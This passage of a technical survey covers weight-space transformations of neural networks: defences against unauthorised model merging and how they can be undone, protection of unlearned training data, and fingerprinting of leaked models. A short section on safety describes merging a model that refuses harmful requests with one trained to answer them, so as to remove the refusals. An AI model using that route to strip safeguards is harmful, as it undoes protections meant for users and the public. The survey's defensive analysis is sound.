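Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tried to merge separately trained networks by first permuting the neurons of one to match the other. They measured success by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

One method pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data. A second pairs neurons with similar weights and needs no data. Reordering one layer changes which weights line up in the next, and finding the best combination of orders for all layers is computationally intractable in general. The second method therefore improves the order of one layer at a time, which takes from seconds to a few minutes. A third method learns the order of the neurons through training. It worked best but needed much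 more computation.

With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues aligned a pair of independently trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, so that no barrier remained between them on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They also constructed networks that no permutation can align, so whether alignment works depends on which solutions training tends to reach. Merging more than two networks is harder because their method aligns each network with the average of the others, and that average may perform badly. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) proposes merging networks in pairs and then merging the results, which takes more computation.

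Lim and colleagues took the opposite approach and designed architectures whose neurons are not interchangeable. They tested the design with some fixed incoming weights and another with a new activation function, which multiplies each neuron's value by a number between 0 and 1 computed from a fixed random mixture of all the neurons' values. The table gives the barrier halfway between two trained networks.

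| Network | Standard | Aligned by Git Re-Basin | Fixed weights | New activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 | 2.52 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.49 |

A negative barrier means the averaged network has a lower loss than the original networks. Averaging worked best, without any alignment, for networks that shared the same fixed weights. These networks were often about as far apart in weight space as standard networks, so distance alone does not determine whether a merge works. Both defences against merging nevertheless aim to increase distance.

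### PaRaMS

PaRaMS reverses the goal of alignment by searching, in each block of neurons, for the permutation that puts the weights as far as possible from those of the public base model. In each attention head, it also multiplies every query coordinate by a random factor and divides the matching key coordinate by the same factor, then does the same with the values and the output weights. This takes about a minute for ViT-B/32, a small image classifier.

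Wei and colleagues fine-tuned copies of this classifier on seven tasks and merged them in pairs. Without protection, a model for car types merged with one for aerial scenes was 70% accurate on cars and 94% on scenes. When they protected only the car model before merging, accuracy fell to 0.5% on cars and 2% on scenes. Accuracy also collapsed with other merging methods and when they merged up to seven models. In a larger classifier, permutation alone reduced the average accuracy of merged models to 5.9%, rescaling alone to 10.9%, and both together to 5.0%.

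In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, models merged with a protected model produced little but noise. A protected Llama 2 that could recognise emotions in text was 99.8% accurate alone, but 21.4% accurate after merging with another Llama 2. Without protection, the merged model was 97.6% accurate. The defence was weaker when only small LoRA matrices were fine-tuned and merged, with accuracy falling from 96.1% to 52.7%.

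Because the base model is public, a person who knows about PaRaMS can search for the permutation and factors that bring the protected weights closer to the base model's. When Wei and colleagues tested this, merged models averaged 84% accuracy without protection, 7% with it and 80% after the recovery attempt. Setting a random 10% of the protected model's weights to zero reduced the accuracy after recovery to 64%, but it also lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%, so the protection no longer left the model's outputs unchanged.

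Distillation got around even this stronger version. The attacker used the protected model's answers to train a fresh copy of the base model and merged that copy instead, reaching 82%. Wei and colleagues consider this impractical because it took 3.8 hours, longer than the 2.6 hours needed to fine-tune a new model. But distillation needs only similar, unlabelled images, while fine-tuning needs labelled ones. No function-preserving defence can prevent distillation, because it uses only the model's outputs.

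### MergeLock

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, leave the neurons alone and transform only attention. Let Q, K and V be the matrices of queries, keys and values in one head, with one row per token, and W_O the head's output weights. For any invertible matrices A and B,

QKᵀ = (QA)(KA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

VW_O = (VB)(B⁻¹W_O)

The top line holds because (KA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = A⁻¹Kᵀ, so A and its inverse cancel. MergeLock builds these changes into the weights. It replaces W_Q with W_Q A, W_K with W_K A⁻ᵀ, W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹ W_O, and makes matching changes to any biases. The paper's derivation drops a transpose in its last step. Each head in each layer gets its own A and B, built from a random matrix, a permutation and a set of scaling factors.

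MergeLock's matrices move the weights much further than PaRaMS does. In one model, fine-tuning had moved the query and key weights in each layer an average distance of 0.3 from the base model. PaRaMS increased this distance to 20, and MergeLock increased it to 270.

Wang and colleagues merged image classifiers fine-tuned on eight tasks in pairs, using task arithmetic, with one model in each pair protected. They then tried to recover the original weights before merging. For PaRaMS they searched for the best permutation, and for MergeLock they searched for the rotation that brings two models' attention weights closest together. These are the average accuracies across all pairs for ViT-B/32, in percent:

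| Protection | Merged directly | Merged after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | – |
| PaRaMS | 10.3 | 85.0 |
| MergeLock | 5.7 | 10.9 |

The paper reports a relative drop of over 95% in most cases. Its tables give average drops of 93% for ViT-B/32, 95% for the larger ViT-L/14 and almost 100% for Flan-T5, a language model tested on eight text tasks. These differences hardly matter, since guessing on a ten-class task gives 10% accuracy. TIES-Merging, which removes small or conflicting changes before adding the rest, and AdaMerging, which adjusts the coefficients using unlabelled data, did no better on protected models.

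However, the recovery attempt partly worked when the tasks were reading house numbers and handwritten digits, bringing accuracy back to between 52% and 61%, compared with 96% for the unprotected pair.

### A stronger recovery attempt

An attacker does not have to use a rotation, which cannot undo the stretching in A. Ordinary least squares may work much better. Suppose a head has a single query coordinate with weights 2 and 4 in the base model. Fine-tuning changes them to 2.1 and 3.9, and MergeLock multiplies both by 50, so the published weights are 105 and 195. The factor that best turns the base weights into the published ones is

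(2 × 105 + 4 × 195) / (2² + 4²) = 49.5

The attacker divides by 49.5 to get 2.12 and 3.94, which are close to the original fine-tuned weights. Multiplying the key weights by 49.5 compensates for this, so the model's outputs stay exactly the same.

The calculation also works for a full matrix. In ViT-B/32, each head's query matrix has 768 × 64 = 49,152 entries, while A has only 64 × 64 = 4,096 unknowns. Apart from rounding, the recovered weights are the same whatever A is. For example, if the factor had been 5,000 instead of 50, the estimate would have been 4,950 and the result would still have been 2.12 and 3.94. Moving the weights further from the base model therefore doesn't protect against this attack. How well the attack works depends on how much fine-tuning changed the weights, which seems to be very little. Wang and colleagues did not test this attack, so their results show resistance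 to rotations but not to attackers in general.

An attacker may have an even simpler way around MergeLock. Since the method does not alter the neurons, the attacker could take all the attention weights from the protected model and merge only the neuron weights. This would transfer only part of what the other model learned, but would need no recovery step. The paper does not report testing this either.

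Wang and colleagues suggest using the matrices A and B as a key. A developer could publish the protected model and give the matrices to selected partners, who would invert them to restore the original weights and then merge as usual. This works algebraically, but they did not test it. The key is useful only if outsiders cannot estimate it from the base model, and the least-squares calculation suggests that they can estimate it closely enough to merge the model.

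### Rotary position encoding

Rotary position encoding puts a rotation between A and its inverse, so a general A no longer cancels. For example, suppose a pair of coordinates is (0, 1) in the query and (1, 0) in the key, and the distance between the tokens rotates the key by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), so the score is 1. If A doubles the first coordinate of the query and halves the first coordinate of the key, the query stays at (0, 1), the rotated key becomes (0, 0.5) and the score falls to 0.5.

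Choosing A at random, as MergeLock does, would therefore damage a model with rotary encoding before anyone merged it. A developer could limit A to the changes rotary encoding allows, which turn and rescale each coordinate pair as a whole, but these should be easy to estimate from the base model. The value-output half of MergeLock still works, because the rotation does not affect values. The models in the paper's experiments do not use rotary encoding, so we don't know how well this half would work alone on a current language model.

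PaRaMS has a similar problem. The proof that it preserves outputs leaves out rotary encoding, which Llama 2 uses. If the random factors differed within a coordinate pair, the protected Llama 2 did not compute exactly the same function as the original. Its accuracy was the same with and without protection, but its outputs could still have differed.

### Protection through training

In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) object that PaRaMS and MergeLock need the full weights and work only on transformers. Many people publish only a LoRA adapter, a set of matrices that users add to their own copy of the base model. If a developer transforms only the adapter, the base model lacks the matching change, so the transformation no longer cancels out.

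The complaint about architecture applies to defences that alter attention, but not to permutations in general. Git Re-Basin permutes the units of ResNets, which have no attention, so a defence could do the same.

Their alternative, TRAP², changes the training. Merging usually multiplies each model's changes by some factor, such as 1/N when someone averages N models. TRAP² therefore trains the changes to work at full strength and fail at other strengths. Let L(s) be the loss when the changes are multiplied by s. Training minimises

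L(1) − λ · average of w(s)L(s)

where s takes random values that are not too close to 1, λ sets the strength of the protection, and w(s) = 1/s gives more weight to small values of s.

Jang and colleagues trained adapters for eight image tasks on ViT-B/32 and merged one protected adapter with seven unprotected ones. They modified the older defences to transform only the adapter. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Without any adapter, the base model scored 42.5%.

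| Protection | Adapter used alone | Merged by task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 48.3 |
| PaRaMS | 87.6 | 48.3 |
| MergeLock | 6.3 | – |
| TRAP² | 88.1 | 23.1 |

MergeLock ruined the adapters themselves, while PaRaMS hardly affected merging. With other merging methods, accuracy was 24% to 42% with TRAP² and 48% to 55% without protection. TRAP² also worked on ConvNeXt, an image classifier without attention, and on two mathematics tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, which uses rotary encoding. When the attacker had task data and fine-tuned the merged model, accuracy rose to 45.5% with TRAP² and 56.9% without protection. Distillation gave 49.2% with TRAP² and 73.8% without protection.

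The main advantage of the other two methods is that a developer can apply them to a finished model in minutes without changing its outputs. TRAP² lacks this advantage. Each training step takes 1.72 times as long, and the developer has to choose λ separately for each dataset. The resulting model also computes a different function from an ordinarily fine-tuned one. Average accuracy was about the same, but accuracy on recognising textures fell from 69% to 66%. The adapter also stops working if a user turns its strength up or down. However, TRAP² leaves no hidden original that someone could recover by undoing a permutation or matrix.

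### Protecting ownership and protecting safety

The main argument for these defences is about ownership. A developer has paid for data and training, and a "free-rider" (Wei and colleagues' term) gets the resulting skill almost for nothing. Wei and colleagues make only this argument. All three papers measure how accurate merged models are on tasks such as recognising images or classifying text, which is a reasonable test of whether a free-rider can copy a skill.

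Wang et al. and Jang et al. also give safety as a reason to prevent merging. Someone might merge a model that refuses harmful requests with one trained to answer them, hoping to keep the first model's abilities but remove its refusals. Wang et al. also warn of models designed to extract personal data from the models they are merged with. None of the three papers measures refusals, harmful answers or leaked data after merging.

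A broken merge's low task accuracy suggests that it would also be of little use for harmful purposes, but an attacker who recovers the weights first gets a working merge. The attacker can also fine-tune the protected model directly on harmful examples. The defences would also block helpful merges, such as merging in a model with stronger refusals. To test the safety argument directly, researchers could take a protected model that refuses harmful requests, try to recover its weights with the best available method, and merge it with an unprotected model that answers such requests. They would then need to measure how often the merged model gives harmful answers and whether those answers are accurate enough to be useful.

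## Hiding deleted training data by moving the weights

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, but a trained model can still contain traces of an example after the original file is gone. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a model. A developer may worry that someone will compare the model before and after the deletion to learn about the deleted data.

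Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the deleted examples. Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) explain in *ZK-APEX* that this is often impractical, because every deletion request would require a full training run on all the remaining data. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the deleted examples. A typical method trains the model further to raise the loss on the deleted data while keeping it low on the retained data.

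### What the change in the weights reveals

These steps change the weights in a way that reveals information about the deleted data. In a model that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, the gradient of the squared error for one example is proportional to the input. If the deleted input was (3, 1), unlearning moves the weights by some multiple of (3, 1), and anyone who subtracts the old weights from the new ones can recover the ratio between the two input values. In a deep network, the relationship is more complicated and the steps on retained data obscure it, but the difference in weights still contains much of the deleted examples' gradients.

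An attacker can use this trace to work out whether a particular example was deleted (membership inference) or to recover the example itself (reconstruction). Some attackers see only the model's outputs, while others have both sets of weights, for instance because the model runs on their own devices.

Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) attribute the leak to two causes. Unlearning usually changes the weights so little that the deleted data accounts for much of the difference. Examples with large gradients also change the weights more, and in their experiments these examples were easier to detect after unlearning. Their defence, WARP, uses teleportation, a technique originally developed to speed up training, to try to reduce both problems.

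### Teleportation as a way to train faster

Marco Armenta and Pierre-Marc Jodoin laid the groundwork in *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020). They give every neuron a non-zero factor τ, with τ = 1 for the network's inputs and outputs. The weight from neuron a to neuron b becomes

w′ = (τ_b/τ_a) · w

and a neuron's activation function f becomes

g(x) = τ · f(x/τ)

They prove that the new network computes the same function. For ReLU and a positive τ, g is the same as f, so this is the rescaling described at the start. For GELU, g differs from f, which lets the rule rescale GELU neurons even though changing the weights alone cannot. Anyone who reads the program can also find the factor in the altered activation function.

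In *Neural Teleportation* (2020), Armenta, Judge and colleagues applied the rule to common image classifiers. Neurons joined by a residual connection must share a factor, and so must all the neurons in one feature map of a convolutional layer. In batch normalisation, the learned scale and offset change but the mean and variance stay the same. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) confirms that the theorem covers batch normalisation, the case people most often doubt. When Armenta and colleagues teleported a small network 100 times, its loss changed by about 10⁻¹⁰ on average, which is rounding error.

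Random factors usually make gradients larger. If the factors are spread evenly between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, the squared gradient of a weight between two hidden neurons grows on average by a factor of

(σ² + 3) / (3(1 − σ²))

which is 3.4 for σ = 0.8 and 6.7 for σ = 0.9. Teleporting a network once before training made it learn faster in all four architectures tested. Moving the weights equally far in a random direction did not help. But larger gradients at a fixed learning rate also mean larger steps, and the published curves are averages over three learning rates of at most 0.01. A higher learning rate might have given some of the same benefit.

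Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, replaced the random choice with a search for the point of equal loss where the gradient is largest. For example, the loss 50a² + ½b² equals 50 at both (0, 10) and (1, 0), but the gradient has length 10 at the first point and 100 at the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step from (0, 10) leads only to (0, 9.9), while one step from (1, 0) reaches the minimum. At the point with the largest gradient, gradient descent moves in the same direction as Newton's method, which uses the full curvature. Mishkin, Bietti and Gower (2024), in *Level Set Teleportation*, prove that teleportation speeds up convergence near the minimum for some convex losses, but does not change the guaranteed rate in the standard convex setting.

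### WARP's objective and its two versions

WARP searches for small gradients instead of large ones, and only on the deleted examples. If θ is the current set of weights and θ′ the new one, it tries to minimise

(sum of squared gradient lengths on the deleted examples at θ′) − β‖θ′ − θ‖²

on the condition that the loss on retained data rises by no more than a small tolerance. The second term rewards moving the weights further away, and β sets how much this counts. WARP works as an add-on to existing unlearning methods. It inserts these moves between the ordinary unlearning steps, either at regular intervals or when the deleted examples' gradients become too large.

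One version uses Armenta and colleagues' change of basis with random positive factors. This preserves every output of a ReLU network exactly, but it makes WARP's two goals conflict. In the one-neuron network used earlier to explain flatness, rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) moves them far from their original values but also makes the output's gradient much larger. Maheri and colleagues use this version mainly to move the weights, and get most of their results with the other version.

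The other version comes from Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Teleportation With Null Space Gradient Projection for Optimization Acceleration*, who wanted to extend teleportation to convolutional networks and transformers. They run a batch of data through the network and record the inputs to each layer. They then find the main directions in which those inputs lie and remove from each weight change the part that acts on them. If the columns of B are these directions, a proposed change ΔW becomes

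ΔW(I − BBᵀ)

For any input x made up of the directions in B, (I − BBᵀ)x = 0, so the layer's output stays the same. The next layer then receives the same input as before, and the same reasoning applies to it and every later layer.

Suppose a layer has weights (2, 5) and the second coordinate of every retained input is zero. Changing the weights to (2, 8) doesn't change the layer's output on any retained input. For example, (3, 0) still gives 6. The output does change for inputs with a nonzero second coordinate, so a deleted input of (1, 1) that used to give 7 now gives 10.

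WARP builds B from a batch of retained data and usually keeps enough directions to cover 95% to 99% of the variation. The retained inputs therefore have small components in the directions in which the weights may move, so a move can slightly change their outputs. To limit this, the algorithm cancels any move that raises the loss on a retained batch by more than the tolerance.

### Results for six unlearning methods

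Maheri and colleagues added WARP to six approximate unlearning methods and deleted about 1% of the training data each time. They ran the main tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier. They measured membership inference by its AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random deleted example a higher score than a random example the model never saw. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the attacker's advantage is the AUC minus 0.5.

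The table shows AUC and test accuracy without and with WARP. The percentages in brackets are the reductions in advantage, calculated from the AUC values.

| Unlearning method | AUC, outputs only | AUC, both sets of weights | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.545 → 0.516 (64%) | 0.642 → 0.614 (20%) | 80.8 → 79.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.543 → 0.526 (40%) | 0.700 → 0.657 (22%) | 81.5 → 81.3 |
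| PGU | 0.636 → 0.631 (4%) | 0.659 → 0.533 (79%) | 80.4 → 80.8 |
| SalUn | 0.572 → 0.565 (10%) | 0.721 → 0.705 (7%) | 80.2 → 80.3 |
| SRF-ON | 0.509 → 0.506 (33%) | 0.670 → 0.629 (24%) | 81.4 → 81.1 |
| BadTeacher | 0.725 → 0.661 (28%) | 0.938 → 0.907 (7%) | 81.6 → 81.8 |

The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 64% for attackers who see outputs and 92% for those who see weights. The 64% figure comes from NegGrad+, where the attack was already close to guessing. The 92% figure comes from PGU, but the reduction calculated from the printed AUC values is 79%. The median reductions are about 31% for attackers who see outputs and 21% for those who see weights. BadTeacher leaked the most, and an attacker with its weights still had an AUC of 0.907 after WARP.

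AUC can hide a small number of very confident detections, so Maheri and colleagues also tested the attacks when set to wrongly flag only 1% of unseen examples. When the attacker saw only the model's outputs, WARP reduced the share of deleted examples detected from 3.0% to 1.4% for NegGrad+ and from 17.7% to 13.7% for BadTeacher. When the attacker had access to the weights, WARP reduced it from 10.2% to 6.1% for SCRUB, although SCRUB did slightly worse with WARP at false-alarm rates below 0.1%. The 1% of deleted examples that the model had memorised most strongly remained much easier to detect. For PGU, WARP lowered the output-only AUC on these examples from 0.910 to 0.875.

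Accuracy fell noticeably only for NegGrad+, by 1.1 percentage points, which partly explains the 64% figure. When Maheri and colleagues compared settings chosen for the highest accuracy, WARP reduced the attacker's advantage by about 18%. They also call the method insensitive to how much of the retained variation the projection covers, since changing this moved the AUC by less than 0.015. But the improvement for NegGrad+ was only 0.029, so a change of nearly 0.015 would matter.

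An alternative defence, adding random noise to every unlearning step, did far worse than WARP. At about the same accuracy, its AUC was 0.650, compared with 0.516 for NegGrad+ with WARP. However, NegGrad+ without any defence had an AUC of 0.545, so the noisy method is a weak baseline for judging WARP.

The evidence on larger datasets covers only NegGrad+. For ViT-B/16, an image transformer, on Tiny-ImageNet, an attacker with the weights detected 17.8% of deleted examples at a 1% false-alarm rate without WARP and 7.5% with it. On ImageNet-1K, the researchers tried to reconstruct 100 deleted images, one at a time, from a ResNet-18 with and without the change of basis. The change of basis raised the average squared pixel error from 0.10 to 0.21. Even without it, the reconstructions were poor, with a typical error of about a third of the full brightness range. Maheri and colleagues leave language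 models to future work.

WARP made unlearning take about 27% longer on average, mostly because of the projections. A faster approximation removed most of this extra time with little effect on privacy or accuracy.

### Where the output-only gain comes from

A transformation that exactly preserves the finished model's function cannot affect an attacker who sees only outputs, so the gains in the table's first column must come from changed outputs. Test accuracy also changed for every method, which shows that the outputs were different.

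These results use the projected version, which holds outputs steady only for data like the retained data. The moves are chosen to shrink the deleted examples' gradients, and the outputs for those examples can change. Maheri and colleagues attribute the gain to the projection, which they say reduces these gradients and makes extreme score margins smaller. A margin is the gap between a classifier's score for one label and its scores for the others, so it is a property of the output.

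This may work by correcting excessive unlearning. Raising the loss on a deleted example can make the model perform worse on it than a model that never saw it, which reveals that the example was deleted. A classifier's gradient for an example is typically small when it assigns the correct label a high probability, so shrinking the gradient could reverse part of the increase in loss. The paper suggests that unlearning may go too far in this way but does not test whether WARP corrects it.

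The timing of the moves could also contribute. WARP makes them during unlearning, so even an exact change of basis could alter the final outputs by affecting the unlearning steps that follow. With NegGrad+, the protected model also went through less unlearning than the unprotected one, because the run with WARP needed fewer passes through the data and took about 32% less time.

The experiments don't separate these effects. One could test this by finishing unlearning without WARP, applying only the exact change of basis, and repeating the output-only attack. The AUC should not change, apart from rounding. Comparing this with exact moves made during unlearning, and then with projected moves, would show how much each contributes.

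The output-only attack was strong because it involved training 64 comparison models and preparing them with the same unlearning method, the same settings and WARP itself. The gains measured with this attack are therefore probably real, but they are evidence for a modified unlearning procedure, not for function-preserving transformations.

### An attacker who realigns the two models

An exact change of basis can affect an attacker who compares weights, because it adds a large movement unrelated to the deleted data. Armenta and colleagues found that very small teleportations move the weights at right angles to the gradient for any data. For the neuron with weights 2 and 3, the output's gradient points along (3, 2) and a small rescaling moves the weights along (2, −3). These directions are at right angles because their dot product is 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0. The rescaling therefore leaves the trace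 of the deleted example in the weights and adds an unrelated change. An attacker who knows which rescalings are possible can try to subtract that change.

Maheri and colleagues tested one such attacker, who searched for the deleted image and the neurons' factors at the same time. When the factors were close to 1, this attack recovered more than an attack that ignored rescaling. The advantage mostly disappeared as the factors became more varied, and was gone at the spread used in the main reconstruction test. The researchers conclude that WARP does more than apply a change that an attacker could reverse.

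This conclusion goes too far, because an attacker could first estimate the factors with the least-squares calculation that seems to threaten MergeLock, then look for the image. Suppose unlearning changes a neuron's incoming weights from (2, 4) to (2.02, 3.98) and the defence multiplies both by 5. The calculation gives a factor of 4.99, and dividing by it leaves an estimated change of (0.024, −0.012) instead of (0.02, −0.02). Apart from a tiny error in scale, the estimate loses only the part of the change that points along the original weights. That is a large share with two weights, but a neuron in ResNet-18 can have 4,608 incoming weights, and the attacker would still lose only one direction. Maheri and colleagues did not test this attack, and they did not realign the models before the membership tests either.

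Realignment would not undo the projected version, because that version changes the network's function and rescaling cannot reverse the change. Most of the membership results with access to weights used the projected version, so they would probably still hold. The reconstruction results are more doubtful because they used the exact version.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that rescaling limits reconstruction. It assumes that the attacker sees the deleted example's gradient after a random factor r has multiplied each coordinate and noise of a fixed size has blurred the result. If the original signal has α times the variance of the noise, one coordinate carries up to

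½ log₂(1 + αr²)

bits of information. With α = 1 and r = 1, this is 0.5 bits. If r² is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability, the average falls to 0.42 bits, although the average of r² is still 1.

The weak point of this defense is that much of the noise blurring the deleted example's gradient comes from the gradients of the retained data, which rescaling multiplies by the same factors. An attacker who knows the factors can divide them out without losing any information. Maheri and colleagues also say that their theorem shows only that a lower bound on the reconstruction error rises, not that the smallest achievable error does.

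Neither version of WARP changes the original model, so an attacker who already has a copy can still use it to test whether an example was in the training data. WARP can only make it harder to learn which training examples the developer later deleted.

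## Recognising a model after its weights have been transformed

Comparing two sets of weights can expose deleted data, and it can also show where a model came from. A developer who shares a model privately with several partners may later find it on a public website and want to know which partner leaked it. A company may fine-tune someone else's model, ignore the licence and claim to have trained it from scratch. When an open-weight model causes harm, an auditor may want to know which model its makers started from.

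A copied model is easy to recognise if nobody has disguised it. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote all the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B as one long vector and measured its cosine similarity to those of other models of the same size. The similarity was at least 0.995 for ten models that began as copies of LLaMA-7B and at most 0.015 for four models with separate origins. Further training therefore barely changes the vector's direction. When Zeng and colleagues forced the direction to change by fine-tuning with a penalty on the similarity, the model's test scores soon fell to the level of random guessing.

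A function-preserving transformation can change the direction of a model's weight vector without changing the model's outputs. If two neurons have incoming weights of 3 and −1, swapping them changes (3, −1) to (−1, 3), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is −0.6. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a random reordering typically brings the similarity close to zero, as expected for an unrelated model. Rotations and uneven rescalings also lower it. These transformations can also erase marks that a developer stores directly in the weights.

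### Writing an identifier with equivalent weights

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, use transformations that preserve a model's outputs to help its developer tell copies apart. Each recipient gets a different but equivalent set of weights, and the choice of weights encodes the recipient's identity.

With the two neurons above, the developer could write a 0 by keeping the order (3, −1) and a 1 by swapping them. Suppose a leaked copy, after some fine-tuning, has the weights (−0.9, 3.1). Their squared difference is 32.02 from (3, −1) and 0.02 from (−1, 3), so the bit is 1.

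For a real layer, Fernandez and colleagues pick 256 random permutations in advance, number them and apply one. The choice of permutation stores one byte. To read the byte, they apply all 256 permutations to the original weights and find the result closest to the leaked weights. They do the same with 256 sets of rescaling factors and 256 sets of rotations for the queries and keys. LLaMA uses rotary encoding, so these rotations only turn pairs of coordinates.

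A LLaMA model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers. In each layer, permuting the neurons and attention heads stores two bytes, rescaling stores two more, and transforming the queries and keys stores one, which gives 160 bytes across the model. Even 32 bytes would be enough for about 10⁷⁷ different identifiers.

Fernandez and colleagues could still read at least 99.4% of the identifier's bytes after adding random noise to the weights, rounding them to 3 bits, setting half of them to zero or fine-tuning the model. They ran the first three tests on 100 marked copies but fine-tuned only one. Reading the full matrices takes about 20 minutes. A quicker version that reads only 100 rows recovered as little as 51% of the bytes after noise, but this is still enough to recognise the model, since 8 matching bytes out of 64 would occur by chance about once in 100 million tests. Writing the identifier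 takes seconds to a couple of minutes and needs no graphics chip.

The transformations changed the outputs slightly because the weights are stored in 16 bits. The most likely next word changed at about 0.2% of positions for each kind of transformation and at 1.8% with all three combined.

To read an identifier, the developer needs both the original weights and the leaked ones. A bigger weakness is that someone who knows the method can overwrite the identifier as easily as the developer wrote it. Fernandez and colleagues say that the developer could then still recognise an unauthorised copy, but could not tell who leaked it. Any identifier written by an exact transformation can be erased by another one, so a mark that survives all such transformations has to change the model's function at least slightly. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses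 part of the problem by using the product of queries and keys, which permutation leaves unchanged, to put permuted weights back in order before reading the mark.

### Products that cancel the transformation

Recognising an unauthorised copy after a transformation requires a fingerprint, a quantity that the transformation leaves unchanged. Unlike an identifier, a fingerprint is already present in the trained weights, so the developer doesn't have to prepare anything before release.

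For attention, the simplest example is the product of the query and key weights. If someone replaces W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K A⁻ᵀ, as MergeLock does, A and its inverse cancel:

(W_Q A)(W_K A⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Suppose an attention head has one query coordinate with weights 2 and 4 and one key coordinate with weights 1 and 3. Multiplying each query weight by each key weight gives a matrix with the entries 2, 6, 4 and 12. Multiplying the query weights by 50 and dividing the key weights by 50 leaves all four entries the same. A developer could therefore use this matrix to recognise a model even after transforming its weights to protect it against merging.

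Rotating the residual stream does change the product. If R is the rotation, the weights that read from the stream become RᵀW_Q and RᵀW_K, and the product becomes RᵀW_Q W_KᵀR. Zeng and colleagues remove the remaining matrices with the help of the token embeddings, which also have to change when the stream does. Let E contain the embeddings of some chosen tokens, one per row. After the rotation it is ER, and

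(ER)(RᵀW_Q W_KᵀR)(ER)ᵀ = E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ

because RRᵀ = I. Each entry of the result is roughly the attention score that two tokens would get if their embeddings went straight into this layer. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula for permutations of the stream, but the algebra is the same for any rotation. They build similar products from the value and output weights and from the two matrices around each layer's neurons. They choose tokens that are rare in ordinary text, because later training changes their embeddings least.

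Zeng and colleagues claim that their products withstand every change that leaves the architecture and outputs alone. This claim is too strong because they leave out the gains in the normalisation layers, which Fernandez and colleagues had used for rescaling. The problem can be fixed by merging each model's gains into the weights that follow them before computing the products.

The similarity of these products was at least 0.99 for eight of the ten models that began as copies of LLaMA-7B. It was 0.94 and 0.91 for the other two, whose developers had continued training them on Chinese text, and at most 0.03 for the four unrelated models.

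HuRef can also work with models whose weights are secret. The owner computes the products privately, and a neural network turns them into a picture of a dog. Related models should produce similar dogs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the picture comes from the weights the owner has committed to. When Zeng and colleagues asked 72 people to match models by their pictures, 94.74% of the answers were correct. But the image generator sometimes drew similar dogs for unrelated models, so the similarity scores are better evidence than the pictures.

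### A known rate of false accusations

To interpret a similarity of 0.91, we need to know how often two unrelated models would score as high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, can calculate this, where "unrelated" means that the two models started training from independent random weights.

Their method relies on permutation. The order of a network's neurons is an accident of its random starting weights, so a version with shuffled neurons was just as likely to come out of training. If a second model is unrelated to the first, it should be no more similar to the original than to the shuffled versions. If it grew out of the first, its neurons will still be in the same order, and the original will stand out. After making T shuffled versions, one can calculate

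p = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffled versions, p can't be lower than 0.01. To get much smaller values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other and measure how closely the pairing follows the original order. An unrelated model with only ten neurons would reproduce the whole order by chance once in 3.6 million cases. Language models have thousands of neurons in each layer, and the test combines results from all layers.

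If the models are unrelated, p falls below 0.01 in only 1% of cases, whatever data the developers used. This holds as long as one of the two models was initialised and trained by methods that treat all neurons alike, as standard methods such as Adam do. A developer that knows how it trained its own model can therefore rely on a low p without trusting the supplier of the other model.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the LLaMA-7B architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs. The table shows some of the results for Llama-2 7B. The third column shows how much the two models' next-word probabilities differ, on a logarithmic scale where a number closer to zero means a larger difference.

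| Compared with Llama-2 7B | Related? | Difference in outputs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Comparing outputs is an unreliable way to tell whether models are related. CodeLlama and Llemma are related to Llama-2, but their outputs differ more from Llama-2's than the outputs of the unrelated LLaMA 7B and Amber do. Testing the weights clearly showed the relationship even for Llemma, whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama-2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, comes from Llama-2 70B.

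### Matching neurons that someone has reordered

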